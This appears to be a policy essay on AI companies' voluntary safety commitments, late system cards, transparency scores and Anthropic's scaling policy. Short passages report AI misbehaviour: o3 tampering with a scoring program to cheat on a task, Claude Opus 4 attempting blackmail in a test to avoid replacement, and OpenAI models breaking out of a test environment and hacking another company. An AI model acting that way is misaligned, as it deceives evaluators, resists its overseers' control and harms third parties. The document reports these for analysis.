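The Seoul text is firmer than the White House's about when to assess risk and what should follow from a bad result. It is less consistent about outside testers. Companies commit to external red-teaming as a current best practice, but elsewhere they promise only to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". A company may withhold details of how it carries out its commitments if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may also change its approach later if it explains why. Companies used this freedom when they rewrote their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

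### GPT-4o and the squeezed week

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, eight days before the Seoul announcement and one day before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single model. According to OpenAI, it matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, did better in other languages and with images and sound, and cost developers half as much. OpenAI released the text and image features first and held back the new voice mode for more safety work.

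In July, the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The three said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Many employees were dismayed at the haste, though they expected the model to pass.

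OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and would allow more time in future. An anonymous member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been squeezed. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said.

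He also said the team had practised the tests in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. He said the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, that it would have little time for its review. By his account, he and senior leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

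The fallback was a real safeguard, because a bad test result would have kept the new version from the public. But under the plan, OpenAI would still launch a version in May whatever the tests found.

Two former employees made similar complaints, but neither complaint is direct evidence about these tests. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the launch.

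The Post did not report why the leaders chose that date. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. If so, OpenAI was again acting on what a rival might do, as it had with ChatGPT. But the conference was hardly a sudden shock, because Google schedules it well in advance. OpenAI had time to plan and still ended up with one week for testing. It could have launched the earlier version in May and the newer one after longer tests, giving up little except a better demonstration.

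### A system card twelve weeks late

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8, 87 days after the launch. It reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. This doesn't contradict the Post, because the single week was for separate tests for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI runs under its own safety framework. The red-teamers had tested unfinished versions for about ten weeks by the launch, and they continued for about six weeks afterwards.

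Much of that work concerned the voice mode, where the old norms held up well. Testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and added a program that cuts off the conversation if the model's voice changes. Of the requests to identify a speaker that the model should have refused, an early version refused 83 percent and the deployed version refused 98 percent. Only a limited group had the new voice mode when the card came out, so most future users could have read about its risks before using it.

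The card came too late for GPT-4o's text and image abilities, which the public had been using since May and which most of the tests for catastrophic risks concerned. On the web version of the card, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low in three of four categories and borderline medium for persuasion. Its framework allowed it to deploy a model rated medium or below. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no new risks from text and images beyond those in its earlier system cards. That is a fair reason for testing GPT-4o less than GPT-4, but it does little to justify publishing late, because reassuring results from a finished test are easy to release on time.

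OpenAI had published GPT-4's system card on launch day, after six months of safety work. By that standard, it kept up documentation and testing only in reduced form for GPT-4o, though it still released the voice mode in stages. OpenAI may have reduced testing partly because the model's text abilities had changed so little. This reason is less able to explain the haste in the final week, since OpenAI's own staff disliked it and the company promised more time in future.

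### Did OpenAI break a promise?

OpenAI probably did not break the White House commitments as written. It had promised internal and external red-teaming, and it did both. The commitments set no minimum length for this testing, so a week satisfied them as well as six months would have. OpenAI had also promised a report on the model, and it published a detailed one. The report appeared twelve weeks after launch, but the commitments set no deadline for it.

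OpenAI cited the White House commitments in the GPT-4o system card as a reason for publishing it, although it could have argued that they did not apply. This suggests that the promise had some influence on the company. The July wording covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market, and GPT-4o only matched an existing model on English text and code. However, its gains in other languages, images and sound make it at least as plausible that the commitments did apply.

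The strongest case for a breach rests on the White House's introduction, which describes a duty to test products before release and publish the results. But the introduction gives the government's view of what companies owed the public, and the companies agreed to the list that follows it. *Moving AI governance forward*, on OpenAI's website, reproduces the list without the introduction. The Seoul commitments came after the launch and also set no deadline for a report on a model.

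### How the sixteen companies scored

In October 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive assessment of whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They used documents available by the end of 2024 and judged each company mainly on its flagship model.

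| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 percent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If they are right, some companies scored high partly because the promises were easy for them to make.

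A longer version of the paper gives the averages for all eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

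The two figures for protecting weights differ because Palantir gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. This was the weakest area by either figure. Eleven companies scored zero by the lower count, though some may have had good reason not to disclose their security measures.

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full credit by default for marking such content. Excluding that commitment lowers the overall average from 53 to about 47 percent.

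Companies followed the release norms most often where disclosure also helps sell a product. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations and five reported the results of adversarial testing. Seven documented internal red-teaming and eight external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all five risk areas on the White House list.

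These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it was. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments, so a company with a low score may still have done good work. Poor work can also score well, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, which left companies in control of their own scores, and because a yes-or-no indicator cannot distinguish a hurried test from a thorough one. OpenAI therefore received full marks for red-teaming for 2024, the year its own staff complained about the tests on GPT-4o. The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the promises.

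### The case for written promises

A written promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. The Post opened its story on GPT-4o with OpenAI's pledge to the White House, and a White House spokeswoman responded that the president expected companies to meet such commitments. Without the pledge, the same facts would have been an internal dispute over OpenAI's schedule. Critics likewise cited the Seoul text when they accused Google of breaking it in 2025. Companies' own policies can also serve this purpose. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's rules might have required it to pause their development.

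Promises can also help lawmakers write later laws. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters told Transformer that voluntary commitments are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototype rules in use. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford compares these commitments to airlines' early safety practices, which later became the basis of federal regulation. He argues that good rules are hard to write for dangers nobody has yet studied well, and that a practice companies have already tried is less likely to backfire when it becomes law.

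Existing law may enforce some promises indirectly. If an AI system causes harm and the victim sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers red-team their models, a developer that didn't will have a harder time defending itself, even if it never signed a commitment. Wildeford draws here on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. US consumer protection law also prohibits deceptive claims to customers, so a company that advertises tests it never ran takes a legal risk.

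A negligence suit usually comes after the harm, and the plaintiff has to link that harm to the missing precaution. Competition can also weaken the standard of care, because if every developer cuts its tests to a week, a week starts to look normal. A claim of deception is hard to prove when a company promised only "robust" testing.

### The case against them

Vague wording is the main problem, because it lets a company do less and still comply. The payoff example in the first section shows why this matters when competition increases. The lab in that example stopped testing once the market share it could win by skipping the test rose above 85, and a shock raised that share to 95. Each point added to the penalty for skipping raises the threshold by one.

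Suppose the lab has also made a public promise, and the embarrassment of being caught breaking it amounts to a further penalty of 20. If the wording is so loose that critics can prove a breach only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 2, the threshold rises to 87, and the lab still stops testing. If the wording is clear enough for critics to prove a breach nine times in ten, the expected penalty is 18, the threshold rises to 103, and the lab keeps testing.

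Companies can also withdraw a promise. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped that pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He says the change may have been justified, but notes that companies face few immediate consequences for such reversals unless governments and the public are paying attention.

A vague promise may do harm if it persuades people that the problem has been solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. It is harder to establish whether such promises have delayed regulation, since the White House presented the commitments it received as a step towards law.

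A precise promise helps only if outsiders can check whether it was kept. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to the team that Leike co-led. The allegation that it never delivered this had to come from unnamed insiders, in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), after OpenAI had broken up the team. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published one. Wildeford reported from the Paris summit in February 2025 that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all published frameworks around that time.

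Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require regular public reports. If OpenAI had promised, even in a single sentence, to publish a system card no later than the day users got the model, anyone could have seen on May 13, 2024 that it had broken that promise.

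## DeepSeek R1 and the late safety reports of 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and use them commercially, offered a free chatbot app, and charged developers a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

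By the following weekend, the app was the top free download in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Stock markets fell on Monday, January 27, because R1 seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power, as The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

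That night Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and that "we will pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely admit that a rival's launch has changed their schedule. Altman didn't name the releases or say whether OpenAI would shorten its tests to bring them forward. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a surprise launch makes the leader less careful, and R1 is probably the closest real example of such a launch.

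### Which releases came with a safety document

The table counts the days from the first public access, including access for paying subscribers only, to the first model card or system card.

| Release | Date in 2025 | Days to safety document | Length and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | January 31 | 0 | System card with risk ratings and outside red-teaming |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2 | About 22 | System card with risk ratings and outside red-teaming |
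| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 17 | None published | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 24 | 0 | System card with tests for dangerous abilities |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 27 | 0 | System card with risk ratings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | 22 | Six pages, little on safety; 17 pages of test details after 34 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 5 | 0 | Short model card; no technical report |
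| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | None published | – |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 16 | 0 | System card with results from three outside testers |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 22 | 0 | About 120 pages |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | 42, by the date on the card | A few pages on refusals, deception and dangerous knowledge |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open weights) | August 5 | 0 | Model card and a paper on deliberate misuse |
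| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7 | 0 | About 60 pages |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18 | 0 | Model card covering training data and safety tests |

Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, came out six days after Altman's post. It may well have been one of the releases he brought forward, but OpenAI never confirmed this. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, yet it took 22 days to publish the safety report, according to TIME. Only subscribers paying $200 a month could use the tool until OpenAI published the report and gave its $20 subscribers access, so OpenAI kept a form of staged release even though its documentation was late.

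The delay mattered because subscribers had been using the model for three weeks before outsiders could read two disclosures in the card. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also explained that it was keeping the model out of its API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of persuasion.

Llama 4 shows that measuring only how long a company takes to publish its safety documentation can make the company look more transparent than it is. Meta published the model card at once, but it was about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Meta had published a long paper on Llama 2 that described which categories of harmful request it trained the model to handle, but it published nothing comparable for Llama 4, which is also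 an open-weight model.

### Days for testing at OpenAI

On April 11, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that they had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a person who was testing o3 at the time, who called the haste "reckless" and said that OpenAI should be growing more cautious as its models became more capable.

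Testers often received a checkpoint, a version of the model saved while training continues, instead of the version that OpenAI later released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The second was about fine-tuning, or retraining a model on specialised data. Testers can use it to estimate what a determined wrongdoer could get out of a model, for example in biology. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for any newer model.

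Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made it more efficient, and that there was no agreed standard for procedures such as fine-tuning. The point about automation is partly fair, because a program can send a model thousands of harmful requests overnight, which would take people weeks. But automation helps much less in finding dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, which is part of the reason for using outside experts.

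Five days after the article, OpenAI released o3 with a system card that supports part of the testers' account. OpenAI wrote that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, had tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. That is longer than "days" suggests but far shorter than six months. OpenAI also wrote that outside testers had received the final launch candidates as well as checkpoints, and that the British and American government institutes had early access.

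METR's short test of o3 still found worrying behavior. In one task, which asked the model to make code run faster, it tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts. Across all tasks, it tried to cheat about 1 percent of the time. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It added that outsiders can offer only limited assurance if all their testing of a model's abilities happens after training. More time for testing at that stage would not remove this limit.

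The accounts of eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence of how long they had and what they were given, and the o3 system card supports what they said about checkpoints. Their accounts are weaker evidence of the total amount of testing, because each person saw only part of it. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 also included work on making the model safer, so comparing that period with a few days of pure testing exaggerates the drop in testing time. Testers nearly always want more time, and satisfied testers have less reason to speak to a journalist. The accounts also cannot show whether longer tests would have changed any release decision.

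OpenAI had also changed its schedule for o3. In February, Altman said OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On April 4, he said o3 would come out within a couple of weeks after all, because OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought and was finding it harder to combine everything. A late change like this could leave testers with little time even without pressure from rivals.

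### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety results. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the launch with three of Google's written promises: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, which also asks companies to report their systems' abilities and limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to fall under the White House promise of a public report.

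Google told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't yet published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a card when they are ready for production.

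A few days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME. It said it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap". Few people would expect a full report on a limited trial, which is a normal step in a staged release, but this release was far wider. OpenAI had similarly called ChatGPT a research preview, and neither company's label changed who could use its model or what they could do with it.

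The first model card appeared on April 16. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw a race to the bottom. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. It reported that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but had not reached a dangerous level in any of them. This time Google also mentioned outside testers, but did not name them.

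For months Google would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) had been one of the model's outside testers. In August, when TIME was preparing a story, Google said the institute had received the model, but only after the public release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

That story, on August 29, was about an open letter signed by 60 members of the British parliament from several parties, including former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in each test, with dates. Google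 repeated that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment by reporting so late and at first mentioning no outside tests. The group also thinks Google broke outright its promise to explain how governments take part, because it didn't answer reporters who asked.

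The second charge is much stronger. Google had promised to explain whether governments are involved, then avoided the question for months, which breaks the promise on any ordinary reading. By contrast, Google said it had assessed risks before deployment, as promised. It had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and no text set a deadline for a report. This loose wording allowed the UK institute's late access, which may matter more in practice because government testers can't influence a release that has already happened.

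Some people who work on AI safety disliked the letter. They thought Meta and xAI had behaved worse than Google. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. The critics also thought that companies face much of the danger before launch, when they use a new model internally, and that a launch-day deadline could make companies rush their tests, so a fixed period of perhaps a month would be better. But a company can also meet a launch-day deadline by launching later. It would need to rush its tests only if it treated the launch date as fixed, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

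### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14 and announced that it would not publish a system card. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini, released two days later, beat it on many benchmarks.

This probably broke no promise. GPT-4.1 was not powerful enough for the White House commitments to apply. In its own safety framework, OpenAI promised to publish test results for "major deployments" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025), but OpenAI decides which deployments are major.

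The exemption has some logic, because a weaker model is unlikely to bring new catastrophic abilities if the company has already tested a stronger one. But a weaker model can still behave differently in ordinary use. Jurinčić, a researcher at the security company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that when the company tested GPT-4.1, it needed four to five hours to write instructions that kept the model under control. He expected many businesses to upgrade from GPT-4o, because OpenAI advertised the new model by comparing the two, and to reuse their old instructions, taking on any new weaknesses. OpenAI had probably skipped a system card for ChatGPT on similar grounds.

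xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 with no safety report at all. The day before, its chatbot on X had praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that his own company, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices but at least did something to assess safety before launch and to document it. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

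The criticism shows that employees of rival companies still considered safety reports normal in mid-2025, even after several of those companies had published their own late. It may also have prompted xAI to publish a model card for Grok 4. The card is dated August 20, although TIME reported nine days later that the company had not yet published one. If xAI ran its tests before launch, six weeks was a long time to take just to write up the results.

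### Same-day reports and a delayed model

Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their cards on time. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included embarrassing findings. In one invented scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. As a precaution, Anthropic released the model under the stricter safeguards that its policy calls ASL-3. OpenAI's GPT-5 card covered biological risks, cyberattacks, deception and flattery, and described red-teaming by several outside organisations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates that card's safety sections the most extensive among five leading companies' documents.

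METR, an outside tester, had about ten days with an early version of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, 15 days with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and several weeks with GPT-5 that summer. These figures cover only one tester, but they don't fit the idea that R1 started a steady decline in outside testing time at OpenAI.

OpenAI also delayed a release for safety reasons while competitors were active. In March 2025 it announced it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. Altman postponed the release in June, saying the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time. On July 11 he postponed it again, this time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5.

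During the delay, OpenAI ran the kind of test the Financial Times had found missing in April. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the retrained model still didn't reach the company's high-risk threshold. They had outside experts review the method.

This is good evidence that OpenAI would still wait when release was irreversible. It isn't conclusive, because a delay can also give a company time to improve its product. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open model that would have made a weaker one from OpenAI look poor. That would explain the delay, but not why OpenAI retrained its own model for harmful purposes, which it didn't need to do to make the model more competitive.

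### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual launches can mislead, so a measure across companies is useful. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities give each AI company up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses about its main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 41, down from 58 the year before, though the method changed a good deal between editions.

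| Edition | Average score | Companies | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new procedure, in which companies filled in their own reports and each published previously undisclosed information on about 17 points. Fewer companies took part in 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues prepared reports for Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and three others. Reports prepared this way scored, on average, about half as high as those that companies wrote themselves.

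The researchers also changed all but nine of the 100 questions in 2025. They wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing a model's abilities in general terms, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Nine companies appeared in both of the last two editions. Their average score fell by about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole, so most of the overall drop comes from a change in which companies were included. Harder questions explain part of the six-point fall. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, some by much more than others.

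| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the higher figures fit their overall average. (The ninth company, AI21 Labs, fell slightly, to 66.)

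Much of the index covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, which have little to do with release norms. Its most relevant result is that only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their main model's risks before release and reported the results at release, while twelve published tests of what their models could do. *AI Transparency Atlas* shows a similar gap across 100 model cards, where technical sections were present more than 90 percent of the time and safety sections often less than half the time.

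Some companies openly cited competition as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic wrote that its information on 27 of the 100 points was proprietary and that it withheld this information to protect its competitive advantages. Google cited trade secrets when it declined to state how much computing power it had used. The causal link to competition is very clear here, but the withheld information concerns how the companies build their models. Neither company cited competition as a reason for withholding the results of safety tests.

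### Was R1 the cause?

The lapses do cluster after R1. In the twelve weeks from R1's release to GPT-4.1's, four of the eight launches in the first table had a late or missing safety document. Of the six later launches, only Grok 4 did. These numbers are so small that moving one launch between the groups would noticeably change the comparison.

Several of these habits predated R1. GPT-4o's system card took longer to appear than any in the 2025 table, and OpenAI rushed that model's final tests. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model in December 2024, and TechCrunch found in April 2025 that it still had no card, though Google had since made it generally available. xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024 without a safety report, so the company had no reporting norm of its own to abandon when it released Grok 3.

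Access for government testers may be different. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes reported that they had jointly tested o1 and shared initial findings with OpenAI before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, but gave it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launch. OpenAI still gave both institutes early access to o3 after R1, so the delay was Google's decision rather than an industry-wide change.

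If R1 was the main cause, the companies most exposed to it should have changed most. Meta and Mistral, the best-known Western developers of open-weight models, had the two largest falls in the index, and R1 was a free substitute for their models. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and depend little on having the most talked-about chatbot, had higher scores than before. This pattern is consistent with R1 being the main cause, but there are other possible explanations. IBM's and Writer's scores may have risen because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Mistral's may have fallen because it didn't fill in its own report in 2025, as it had in 2024, and because its main model was no longer open.

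That explanation fits Anthropic less well. Its models competed directly with R1, yet it published a full system card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1 came out. Competition from R1 evidently didn't force a company to publish late.

On January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later, his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that growth policies should come before safety. Nolan and Kahn list both the new politics and the growing rivalry as possible reasons for companies to retreat from their promises. Dates alone can't separate the two, because weaker political pressure and competition from DeepSeek could each have led companies to delay or skip safety reports in the same weeks.

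The direct evidence of motive points more to competition in general than to R1. Accounts of the Financial Times report name Google, Meta and xAI as rivals, but not DeepSeek. In the same week, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). Google said it wanted to reach more people "asap" but didn't mention DeepSeek. Only Altman's post connects R1 to a company's release dates, and R1 could plausibly explain only one lapse, the late card for Deep Research. R1 probably sped up some launches at OpenAI and put pressure on Meta, but the habit of publishing safety reports late had begun in 2024.

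Google's case also suggests that a lapse can be temporary. The company published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release in November 2025, when competition was no weaker than in March. Public criticism may have helped, and so may California's Senate Bill 53, passed two months earlier. From January 2026, the law required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they released a new frontier model. Reports published on time after that date are therefore weak evidence that the voluntary norm had recovered.

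## Safety frameworks rewritten to depend on rivals, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, several developers rewrote their safety frameworks so that some of their safeguards depended on what rivals did. This differs from publishing a safety report late, which departs from a company's usual practice but doesn't change its rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks, and its successive versions show the change most clearly.

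### How the 2023 policy was supposed to work

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and later described its central idea as a set of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what protections such powerful models would need.

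Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop developing and deploying the model until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still in force at the start of 2026, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

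Such a promise can change a company even if it never has to pause. When a launch can't go ahead without certain safeguards, the people who want the launch also want the safeguards. Anthropic called this a forcing function. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of GovAI, an AI policy research group, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. The Seoul commitments were part of the reason.

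On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its own policy in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed tests. The admission was candid and the reason sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a breach by loosening the rule.

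### ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

The policy's most important test came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. But it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, since its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Because of this uncertainty, it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

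Anthropic later said it had developed more accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. Competition was intense that spring, and Google and OpenAI had just released models whose safety documents came late or not at all. This is a fairly clear case of a company doing more than it otherwise would have because of a written rule, while its rivals were doing less.

However, Anthropic had amended the rule eight days earlier. ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights from many kinds of thief, and had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak of the public model than through theft by an employee. That reasoning is plausible, but outsiders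 can't tell whether the company could have met the earlier standard in time, and a change so close to a launch invites the suspicion that it could not.

The episode also did not test Anthropic's promise to pause. The safeguards were ready when the model was, and Anthropic said they had come at a reasonable cost, so it remained unknown what the company would do if safeguards were a year late.

### The competitor clause spreads

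From the beginning, Anthropic's policy had an exception for the behaviour of others. Under the 2023 version, which Williams and Freund quote, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

In October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much broader. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it would then also press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception had required a bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. Both versions were in a footnote, so few readers noticed how conditional the policy had become.

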